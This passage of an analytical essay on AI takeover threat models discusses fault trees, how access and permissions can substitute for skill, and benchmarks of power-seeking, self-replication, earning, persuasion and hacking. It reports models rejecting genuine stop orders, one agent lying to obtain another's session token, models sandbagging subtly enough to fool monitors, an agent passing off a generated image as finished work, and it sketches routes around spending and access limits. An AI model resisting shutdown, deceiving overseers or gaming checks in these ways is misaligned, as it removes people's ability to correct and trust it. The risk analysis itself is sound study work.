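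Some invented numbers show how these combine. Say that keeping her job is worth 20 to her and the money is worth 100, while the lying and stealing would cost her 30 and failure would cost her 60. At even odds the theft is worth

0.5 × (100 − 30) − 0.5 × 60 = 5,

so she keeps her job. If she became a better hacker and her chance of success rose to 90%, the theft would be worth 57 and she would do it. Her motives are the same in both cases. A weak model that never seeks power may therefore be poor evidence about a stronger model with the same motives.

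Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already meet many of the agency and motivation prerequisites, because companies want agents that can plan and finish long jobs. He is less sure about the time horizon, since few commercial tasks require an AI to care about the distant future. He finds the argument about incentives much less clear, and says his earlier work left it too vague.

### One model in two deployments

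Motive is hard to observe, so Stix and colleagues concentrate on three things outside the model: the tools it has (affordances), what people authorise it to do with them (permissions), and where people use it and what job they give it (deployment context). A military system that only transcribes archives poses a different risk from one that selects targets, even in the same army. Stix and colleagues treat critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as high-stakes contexts because malfunctions there could do severe damage and spread before anyone could respond.

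Suppose the freight company from the first section uses the same model for two jobs.

| | Archive clerk | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Transcribes old shipping records | Plans routes and pays port fees |
| Affordances | A folder of scanned pages | Email, a bank account, a cloud account |
| Permissions | Read the scans and save text | Write to ports, make payments, rent machines |
| Obtain money | No direct route | Could divert payments |
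| Obtain computing power | No direct route | Could rent machines |
| Win human helpers | Only through text that staff later read | Could email captains, port staff and contractors |
| Become hard to remove | Unlikely, since the records can wait | Possible, if ports come to rely on its schedules |

Testing the model alone would give the same result for both jobs, yet only the scheduler has an easy way to start on most of the subtasks. Taking away its cloud account would stop it from renting machines directly, but it could still email a contractor and ask them to rent the machines. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to consider every action an affordance could enable. This example suggests deployers should also consider what several affordances could enable together.

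### Measuring motive and skill together

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, divide the risk of losing control into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They split these into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, hacking and sabotage, and measure them with 29 tasks. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and five of Alibaba's Qwen models.

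Each model's overall score is the product of its three factor scores, so a very low score on one factor keeps the overall score low. Overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. These aren't probabilities of losing control. A model with about 0.4 on every factor would get 0.06, and one with about 0.55 would get 0.17.

To test whether the score predicted failures, the researchers ran each model through 400 simulated cases, 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios. They counted a case as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and another model, GPT-4.1, did not detect this when checking the record afterwards. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.54 to 0.95, because there were so few models. Across individual pairs of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57.

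These results are weaker evidence about motive than they first appear, because the published examples push the models towards harm. In one, the agent has instructions to keep a hidden copy of malicious code that it is supposed to delete, so a model that keeps the copy may only be following them. Huang and colleagues also built the scenarios from the same aspects that make up the score. The correlation therefore shows that quick tests of the parts can predict how models behave in longer simulations of the same behaviours, but not that either kind of test predicts a real loss of control.

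GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in monitoring evasion. Most models were good at recognising that they were being monitored, averaging 0.71 for situational awareness, but were much less inclined to act on it, averaging 0.18 for deliberately underperforming and 0.21 for sabotage. Letting Qwen models reason at length before answering raised their motive scores by 18% to 33%, so a change that improves skill may also affect motive.

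Researchers can also change a model's motives with little effect on its skills. Extra training against one Qwen model's worst motives cut its failure rate from 32% to 25% and barely affected its general benchmark scores. Describing that model's likely kinds of evasion to the monitor reduced the rate further, to 22%.

None of the three factors covers access, because each scenario supplies the tools the model needs. The archive clerk and the scheduler would get the same overall score.

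### How often models seek power in ordinary work

The prompts in *SysAdmin* are milder. The benchmark makes a model the administrator of an isolated Linux computer and gives it ten routine tasks in a row, such as creating an account that can only read certain files. Power-seeking means that the model goes beyond what the task needs, for example by also giving itself unrestricted access. The instructions either include or omit a threat to terminate the model if it passes fewer than 70% of the tests, and either include or omit a warning that people will review its work for shortcuts, which makes four conditions. Seven models did the ten tasks ten times under each condition, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

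An AI judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%, and human reviewers agreed on 40. The table lists the corrected rates, along with the models' average scores for resisting attempts to change their goals, which the benchmark counts separately.

| Model | Power-seeking rate | Resistance score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.71 |
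| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.00 |

The highest rate may partly reflect confusion, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of later tasks and sometimes guessed what they involved and started on them without being asked. The most common kind of power-seeking across all models was an unauthorised change to the computer's set-up, which is far less serious than a takeover.

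The resistance scores are more worrying. During some runs, the researchers sent a security alert, with the correct code, ordering the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%. Claude's stated reason was that somebody might have stolen the code, because the alert came as a user message rather than a system message. A careful human administrator might suspect the same, but a model that mistakes a genuine stop order for a trick is harder to stop, whatever its motive.

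Low rates of power-seeking may also reflect limited persistence. Grok 4 Fast usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition. Across all models, power-seeking occurred in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. More persistent models might therefore seek power more often, although confusion may explain part of the pattern in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

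The true rates could be higher than those in the table. The reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks the judge had passed, found no mistakes, and assumed the rest were fine. If the judge was wrong about just 1% of the 2,749, there would be about 27 more cases beyond the 40. The runs were also short, so they reveal little about what an agent would do over weeks of work.

### Keeping a goal for long enough

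A takeover could take months or years, and an agent that lost track of its goal early on would not complete it. Researchers call movement away from a goal during a long run "goal drift".

The newest results suggest that agents can keep to a goal for hours. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a November benchmark, has coding agents build browser games over runs of around a thousand model calls. An AI reviewer sampled steps from each quarter of the run and judged that 96% to 100% of them still served the assigned goal. Agents did depart from their original plans. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its plan fell from 100% to 91.4% by the last quarter, mostly because it was doing work approved after it wrote the plan. An AI attempting a takeover would also need to keep its goal while changing its plan. But these agents were doing what their users wanted, so nobody was trying to stop them.

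Longer runs can still go badly wrong. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey from August 2026, discusses Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. Such failures would be a serious obstacle for a single agent with a long plan, but less serious for thousands of copies that could replace one another.

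The survey also warns that constraints can disappear when software condenses an agent's history to save space. The agent might then remember its goal but forget what it must not do to achieve it, and it would still get a perfect score on a test that measures only goal retention.

Two papers from March 2026 tested agents under pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, recent models were told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. They resisted attempts to distract them, but often drifted from the goal when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* found that persistence depends on the goal. Coding agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up either. Violations tended to become more common as a run went on.

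Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (May 2025) followed agents over more than 100,000 tokens and found at least some drift in all of them. Agents seem to have improved since then, but the tests are too different to show by how much.

People supplied the goals in all these studies, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether a goal that a model picked up by accident in training would last as long. Better persistence makes agents more useful, but it could also remove a safeguard. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that the danger from deceptive agents is currently limited because agents cannot pursue goals steadily over long periods.

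### How skill and access can replace each other

Access is a condition, but a skilled AI may be able to change what it has access to. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulations, an agent dealing with an emergency had no direct access to a database. It told another agent that it needed that agent's session token, which works like a temporary password, to piece together a timeline of the incident. This was false, but the other agent shared the token. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access when they attacked Hugging Face.

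How much skill an AI needs to get past a limit depends on what enforces it. Suppose the freight company allows its scheduler to spend no more than $5,000 a day. If this limit appears only in the agent's instructions, it holds only as long as the agent obeys, which depends on the agent's propensity. If the bank blocks payments above the limit, the agent has to deceive the bank or find another source of money, which depends on its capability. When an analyst writes "spending limit" in a tree without naming who enforces it, readers can't tell which case applies.

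People can also make skill unnecessary by granting access. In *AI 2027*, officials let Agent-5 direct the construction of factories, so it doesn't have to break into any. One broad permission can replace several subtasks. Stix and colleagues point out that a system with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without its overseer knowing. It then needs less skill at hacking or concealment.

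In a tree, access belongs above an OR gate whose branches are "people grant it" and "the AI obtains it". If the AI does poorly on a hacking test, that lowers the estimated probability of only the second branch. Either way, the AI still depends on the people who maintain its hardware.

### Whether limits on access can last

Stix and colleagues favour governing access now because it can be done without agreeing on which capabilities are dangerous. A company can list an agent's tools and remove those it doesn't need, even if nobody understands the agent's motives. They would also rule out some deployments altogether, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

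Stix and colleagues don't expect restrictions on AI systems to work indefinitely. Restrictions make an AI less useful, so companies and governments will have growing reasons to loosen them. More capable systems might also persuade people to grant more access, or find ways around the limits. Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has or could obtain enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something went wrong. They argue that most paths from there eventually lead to a loss of control, since even an aligned system could malfunction. They give no probabilities, so "most" refers to the number of branches in their model, not to how likely the outcome is.

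Carlsmith explains why limits might also lose their effect on an AI's incentives. An AI that could take over easily by many routes would have little reason to fear failure, and it could probably find a route that avoided anything it was unwilling to do. Even a slight preference for power might then be enough to motivate a takeover. In the employee's case, if success were certain and required no lying or stealing, she would take money worth 21 to her over a job worth 20.

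He doesn't think such an AI is inevitable. By the time anyone built a superintelligence, slightly weaker AIs might already be improving computer security and helping to monitor the new system. That would make it harder for one system to take over alone, but people would depend on the weaker AIs, which might join a takeover attempt or stop following instructions.

The two views are compatible if they apply at different times. As long as a model can't get around the bank's payment limit, the limit blocks one source of money regardless of the model's goals. A list of the model's permissions doesn't show when that will stop being true. Governing access therefore doesn't remove the need to measure capability, because somebody has to keep testing whether the model can defeat the limits people rely on.

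## Capability tests built from takeover subtasks

To test whether a model can do part of a takeover, a tester has to turn a subtask into a job that the model can attempt in a laboratory and that a person can grade. For example, the tester might replace "Obtain computing power", which is too vague, with "Here is a funded cloud account; get this program running on a rented machine." The tester has to decide what counts as success, what the model starts with, and which parts to simulate because doing them for real would be unsafe or slow. Each decision makes the result easier to interpret but removes some of the original subtask. In this example, the model no longer has to find the money or open the account.

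### The ARC Evals tasks of 2023

ARC Evals, the research group now called METR, built an early suite of such tests to measure autonomous replication and adaptation. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as having this ability to the extent that it can, on its own, make money, turn money into computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself, and notice when a strategy is failing and try another. The definition doesn't require the system to steal its own weights, because the group wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody else leaked or stole them.

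They wrote 12 tasks. Six of these match parts of the definition fairly closely.

| Part of the definition | Tasks that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Make money | Set up a Bitcoin wallet; obtain a consenting student's login through a deceptive email |
| Obtain computing power | Get an open-source model running on a rented server |
| Install and improve itself | Write a new AI agent; make its own software restart after a failure; retrain a small model to handle longer texts |
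| Replace a failing strategy | No separate task, but the harder tasks all call for it |

The other six test more general skills, such as finding a fact on Wikipedia or making a phone call through an online service.

Kinniment and colleagues chose 12 tasks that they thought were easier than replicating in the real world, so a model that fails them probably can't replicate. Passing all 12 is much weaker evidence that a model can replicate, because it might still fail at an obstacle that the tasks left out.

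The researchers tested four agents, three based on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. Each agent tried each task once, for a total of 48 runs. Nine succeeded, all on the four easiest tasks. In one attempt at the deceptive email, the agent researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page, and then got stuck while signing up for web hosting. In the restart task, one agent tested its work with a command that would have shut the agent down if its software had really been on that machine.

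Some agents could hand work to other copies of the same model, but they often left out information the other copy needed, such as account details. This is early evidence about coordination, which most of the written scenarios require but the published lists hardly cover.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from able to replicate, but they warned against assuming the same of the next generation. Better scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools), further training or a larger model might improve the results. They had already seen one sign of this when the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an early version, although OpenAI had trained it further to make it more helpful and less harmful, not more autonomous.

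The tests measured only ability. When a model refused, a person replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to make a plan, and the run continued. This happened ten times in the email attempt described above, or for about 6% of the agent's actions. The standard instructions for the simplest agent also gave it the ultimate goal of gaining and keeping control of as many resources as possible. Because the testers supplied the motive, the results don't show whether the models would have tried any of this unprompted.

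### RepliBench and the stages of self-replication

RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication more finely. Its 20 evaluations cover tasks at four stages: getting hold of a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new machines, and keeping access to them. The tasks include simplified versions of passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

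The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results over time for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The five best models tested in the third quarter of 2025 did well at obtaining money and computing power, but they struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep access. The 2023 agents had also failed to keep themselves running. These weaknesses matter in a takeover because an AI that loses its machines whenever somebody restarts them is fairly easy to remove. In the freight story, renting more servers won't help the agent for long if its copies stop working.

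A 60% success rate across separate tasks does not mean a 60% chance of replicating. A model that always passed seven of the 11 evaluations and always failed the other four would score 64%, but its ability to replicate would depend on whether those four are under AND gates or OR gates.

The Institute also doesn't assume that a model that passes the individual tasks could replicate itself in the real world. The model would need to complete several actions in a row without anybody noticing, and the benchmark's tasks are simpler than their real counterparts. The Institute judged that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed at self-replication outside a controlled setting, and it had no evidence of any model attempting it spontaneously.

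These judgements cover models released by October 2025. The success rate rose from 5% to 60% in about two and a half years and has probably risen further since then, though perhaps unevenly across the stages.

### Earning money

RepliBench tests whether a model can obtain some money, but a takeover may require a lot. One way to measure how much a model can make is to have it run a simulated business, such as the vending-machine company described earlier. However, the simulation's designers decide how customers and suppliers behave, so a model that makes a profit there may not make one in a real market.

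*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 240 projects that people have already completed for pay, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. They include 3D modelling, architecture, video and data analysis. An agent receives the brief and the files it needs. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The professionals took 29 hours on average, and the average price was $633, though half of the projects cost $200 or less.

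When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than eight months later the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, completed 15.8%. That is about 38 projects, up from six. With so few projects, chance could move the newer figure by four or five percentage points in either direction.

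The newer agents also had more help. They could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each piece of work before they submitted it. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the set-up rather than the models, but this hardly matters for assessing takeover risk, because an AI trying to earn money could use the same set-up.

Christiano said in November 2026 that the best rate had risen from under 2% to about 40% in a year. His starting figure is slightly too low. The Center's announcement supports a rise only to 15.8%, though 40% might be right for models released after it.

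If clients pay only for work they accept, and the accepted projects have the average price, an agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time would earn about $100 per attempt, up from $16 at the launch rate. The Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. It would lose about $50 per attempt if it used the whole budget, and would make a profit only if it spent less than about $100 on average. A 40% success rate would bring in about $253 per attempt, which would be profitable even at the full budget.

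An agent choosing its own work could do better by taking only the kinds of job it was good at. These could include long jobs, because the Center found that success rates did not fall for projects that took humans longer. The models took minutes to do coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music.

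However, the benchmark leaves out much of what a freelancer does. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with a client, physical work, or a long wait before the result can be evaluated. An agent therefore doesn't have to find customers, agree a price, prove its identity or collect its pay. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and two related benchmarks are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could automate whole digital professions.

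That objection matters more for economics than for the study of takeover. An AI could pay for servers without replacing architects, as long as its income exceeded its costs, and it could earn enough from a small part of one profession. The missing account and payment steps are a more serious problem, because an AI that failed at either would go unpaid however good its work was.

Some real clients may also have lower standards than the benchmark. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, although its 3D model was crude and unfinished. An evaluator who opened the 3D model would see this, but a client in a hurry might pay for the picture. An automated judge that the Center tried out accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. An AI that cheated might therefore earn more than its score suggests,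 at least until clients complained.

### Persuading people

An AI in a takeover might need to win over a supplier, an employee or an official. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on a simpler kind of persuasion, with 6,923 people in total. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions compared with that group.

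| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The four best human persuaders in each group except the first won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No human scored above the AI average. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

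The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent an average of 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

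This advantage therefore depends on an affordance, a channel that carries long, fast messages. The freight company's agent could use such a channel when emailing contractors. If it paid a person to speak for it in a meeting, that person would have to talk at a human pace, and the agent might be no more persuasive than a good debater. Limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages could remove the advantage without making the model less capable.

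In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity increased it by 7 pence. This experiment comes closer to testing the ability to obtain resources than an opinion survey does, because people gave up real money, but the sums were very small and went to a cause that many of them would have supported anyway.

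The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The fading matters less if the AI needs a single act, such as a signature on a contract, than in a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which officials have to trust the AI for years. An AI could keep talking to its helpers, but the experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would stop the effect from fading.

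The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, talked to a stranger for about 14 minutes, and heard nobody argue the other side. An official deciding whether to shut down a system would have colleagues, and some of them would presumably disagree with the AI. The participants also risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, while someone who helped an AI against their own employer could lose their job or their freedom. The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI can beat skilled people at ordinary persuasion by text, but much weaker evidence that it could recruit accomplices.

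### One attack from start to finish

The tests above each cover one subtask, while an end-to-end test requires a model to complete a whole chain of subtasks in a single run. The UK AI Security Institute has an end-to-end hacking test called The Last Ones, in which a model attacks a simulated company network and tries to take data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. A model gets five attempts and can process up to 100 million tokens per run. Its score depends on how many milestones it reaches, so it can get partial credit for an unfinished attack.

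Partial credit helps testers see progress long before any model finishes, but it can hide a large difference in danger. Suppose one model always stops after 16 of 32 steps, while another completes all 32 in half its runs and fails at the first step in the rest. Both average 16 steps, but only the second ever gets the data. Testers therefore need to know how often a model finishes as well as how far it gets on average.

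Five runs are a small sample. A model with a 30% chance of completing the attack on each run would fail all five about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and a tester might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't do it. An attacker who can run thousands of copies would soon succeed, provided the early failures didn't alert the defenders.

Multiplying a model's success rates on separate steps can overestimate or underestimate its chance of completing the whole chain. When testers examine step 20 separately, they set up the network as if the first 19 steps had gone well. In a full run, the model starts step 20 from whatever it has actually done, including mistakes it hasn't noticed, which can make the chain harder than the separate tests suggest. But the model may also find a way around a step or go back and try again, which can make the chain easier.

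The Institute's 2025 report includes results for the first three of nine "flags" in a simulated network. Flags are short pieces of text that a model finds as it advances through an attack. Models were increasingly able to get the easiest of the three but rarely got the other two. Because the Institute measured success on each flag in isolation, the results show that some stages of the attack were hard in themselves. They don't establish that models had the skills but couldn't combine them, even though the best models were by then completing half of the Institute's separate apprentice-level hacking tasks.

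To measure how much worse a model does when it has to combine the stages, testers need its results on both the separate stages and the whole attack. A model that passes each of nine stages 90% of the time from a correct set-up would finish the whole attack about 39% of the time if the stages were independent and it had one try at each. If it finished only 10% of the time, its errors must be carrying over from one stage to the next. If it finished 60% of the time, it would be recovering from mistakes or finding shortcuts, or its failures would be concentrated in a few bad runs.

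In a clearer example from the same report, models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they struggled to complete a design from start to finish. A common error was putting the sequences in the wrong order.

Like the Gemini scores described earlier, these results predate the attack on Hugging Face and are a poor guide to the limits of today's models.

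### What the testers supply

Each of these tests measures a model together with the tools, time and help it received. The Institute spent two weeks improving one model's hacking tools and instructions, without changing the model itself, and its success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved set-up could also reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a basic one needed. A low score may therefore mean only that nobody has yet found the best way to use the model, which is why the Institute says it may generally underestimate what models can do.

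Help from testers can make a success look more impressive than it is. In most of the 2023 tasks, the agents received working accounts because they often failed to create their own. Agents in the Remote Labor Index receive a clear brief and all the files they need. In the donation experiment, the researchers told the AI which persuasive strategy to use. Such help makes sense when measuring a particular skill, but a model acting against its owners' wishes might have to work without it.

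An AI attempting a takeover would also face people trying to stop it. A bank may freeze an account after one suspicious payment, and a company that discovers an intruder may disconnect the affected machines. A test without defenders can't show how well a model would cope with such responses. Simulated defenders would help only if they behaved like the people and institutions the AI would meet.

A test that orders a model to copy itself or steal data does not show whether the model would do so unasked. A model's inclinations can also affect how well a test measures its ability. The Institute found that models could deliberately underperform when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors, but it had not detected any doing so unprompted. If a model did underperform unprompted, its failures would not be reliable evidence that it lacked the skill.

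Analysts should therefore include the test conditions when they add a result to a takeover tree, as in "can rent and set up a server, given a funded account". The freight company's scheduler already has a funded account. The same score would not show whether the archive clerk could get one.

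## Whether the tests measure the subtasks they stand for

Even when testers state all their conditions, a test may measure something other than the subtask an analyst has in mind. In the persuasion experiments described above, AI changed people's answers to survey questions more than canvassers or elite debaters did. But the freight company's agent would need a contractor to rent servers for it, hide this from an employer and keep doing so for months. An analyst who uses the survey result as evidence for "win human helpers" in a takeover tree is assuming that success at changing opinions predicts success at recruiting accomplices.

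### Three kinds of validity

Uuk and colleagues judge tests by three kinds of validity, which they take from a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In a persuasion test, a person's rating might rise because they learned new facts, trusted the AI, or wanted to be agreeable, and not all of these would help the agent get its servers. One check is whether different tests of the same property give similar results. Persuasion tests do fairly well on this check, since AI also beat canvassers at raising money for charity.

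Content validity is the degree to which a test covers the whole property it is meant to measure. To recruit someone, the agent would have to find a suitable person, gain their trust, offer them something and calm them when they became frightened. The survey experiments cover a single conversation, so they test only part of this subtask.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. The survey participants, unlike the contractor, risked nothing.

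A test can improve in one respect and stay poor in another. For example, if researchers repeated the survey with government officials, they would learn more about officials, but still only about their opinions.

### What 19 studies add up to

Uuk and colleagues applied these standards to 19 studies of eight properties that researchers treat as necessary for loss of control. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 study-property pairs. Three of the authors independently rated each pair on each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and a majority vote settled most disagreements.

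A single "insufficient" rating makes a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, two or more "reasonable" ratings make the property "highly plausible", and fewer make it "weakly plausible". If the study found evidence against the property, the labels become "highly implausible" and "weakly implausible". The overall judgement on a property depends on whether evidence for or against it dominates, and evenly divided evidence counts as speculative.

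| Property | Studies for | Studies against | Judgement | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (pursuing goals autonomously) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Narrow range of tasks |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative | The studies disagree |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Could be inconsistent behaviour |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Cooperative participants, narrow settings |
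| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in scoring) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Artificial conditions |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Staged crises that steer the model |
| Situational awareness | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible | Memorised material could explain positive results |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible | Heavy prompting |

Seven of the 25 pairs received a "reasonable" label for construct validity, one did for content validity, and none did for external validity. The only study to receive a "highly" label found that models failed tests of situational awareness.

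"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. A better study could change the label to "highly plausible" with no change in the AI, and the label might not change even if an AI became far more dangerous. It therefore gives an analyst no basis for entering a probability, such as 20%, in a fault tree.

Replication is labelled "speculative" because the rule gives that label when there is one study on each side. The label is especially easy to misread as a sign of poor studies, but both had reasonable construct validity and neither received an "insufficient". One reported that models had replicated themselves without human help. The other, which introduced RepliBench, found that models fell short of what replication would require. These findings may not conflict, because here, as in the published lists, "replication" can mean only making a copy or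 also paying for the machine and staying undetected. Neither study showed a model replicating through a realistic series of obstacles.

The ratings are uncertain. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores, but they chose "proceed with caution" so often that they would have agreed on many by chance. One standard measure that corrects for chance gives 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, and another that is less distorted by lopsided ratings gives 0.67. Uuk and colleagues also estimated that stricter raters would have called six of the eight properties speculative, while more lenient raters would have raised agency and strategic deception to "highly plausible" and situational awareness from weakly implausible to weakly plausible.

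A more serious limitation is that the studies cover only models available by mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues, who were still working on their analysis in May 2026, describe these models as one generation behind the frontier. Positive findings remain useful because newer models can probably do whatever these could, but findings that a model couldn't do something soon lose their value. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the one negative judgement in the table already looks doubtful.

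### TakeOverBench

Uuk and colleagues ask how good the tests are. TakeOverBench, a website launched in January 2026, uses existing tests to track how close AI is to a takeover. Otto (2026) announced it in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* on behalf of the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The site describes four takeover scenarios, lists the capabilities each one needs using the 2023 list by Shevlane and colleagues, and pairs the capabilities with public benchmarks. The table shows six of these pairs, with scores from the site's *Benchmarks* page from about April 2026.

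| Capability | Benchmark | What the AI does | Best score | Months since update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI development | MLE-bench | Enters past machine-learning competitions | 61% | 4 |
| Cyber-offence | CyBench | Solves hacking exercises | 55% | 6 |
| Long-term planning | METR's time horizon | Completes software tasks | 12% | 4 |
| Persuasion | MakeMeSay | Tricks another AI into saying a secret word | 60% | 13 |
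| Political strategy | ForecastBench | Forecasts events | 23% | 7 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | Does parts of self-replication | 68% | 13 |

Some of the links between tests and subtasks are weak. Predicting an election is a different skill from winning one, and an AI that can trick another AI into saying a word may be unable to recruit a contractor. Deception, one of the nine capabilities on the 2023 list, has no benchmark on the page.

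The link between AI development and MLE-bench matters most, because the site lists AI development as the only capability needed for takeover by self-improvement. According to *When Agents Train Algorithms*, MLE-bench consists of 75 competitions that researchers at OpenAI selected by hand from the website Kaggle. In a typical competition, the organisers have already chosen the problem, the data and the measure of success. According to *MLRC-Bench* (2025), the agent submits "single-script code", which testers score on performance. TakeOverBench quotes a much broader definition of AI development, which includes building new AI systems from scratch. An AI trying to improve itself would also have to decide which ideas to test, without an organiser to define success.

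According to Live Science's *Scientists design new 'AGI benchmark'*, MLE-bench's creators think a model able to solve a "large fraction" of its competitions could probably do many open-ended machine-learning tasks by itself. A score of 61% is arguably a large fraction, but the benchmark can't confirm the prediction because it contains few open-ended tasks. RE-Bench, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, is a closer match to that kind of work, with seven open-ended research engineering tasks. Testers can compare an AI's results with those from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts.

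CyBench covers finding software weaknesses and writing code to exploit them. The definition also includes avoiding alert defenders and hiding subtle bugs in code written for someone else, which CyBench doesn't test. The score, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also already six months old in the April copy. Three months after that copy, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it would have been badly wrong to read 55% as "about halfway to dangerous."

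TakeOverBench's developers acknowledge much of this, warning that some scores may not reflect the associated capability and that experts may disagree about which scenarios are likely. The site displays the age of each score to show the need for new tests. According to the launch announcement, nobody knows exactly how much of each capability would be dangerous. That makes the percentages hard to use, since 100% on a benchmark isn't tied to the level a takeover would need.

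### The time horizon as a measure of planning

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. TakeOverBench's 12% is Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of just under five hours divided by 40 hours. The site's developers originally set 100% at eight hours, which would have given the same model about 60%.

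A model with a five-hour horizon doesn't necessarily plan five hours ahead, or even work for five hours. Many long coding tasks consist of small repairs that the model can check immediately by running the program. TakeOverBench's definition of long-term planning also requires adapting to adversaries and coping with new situations without much trial and error. The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, which is low for one stage of a long plan.

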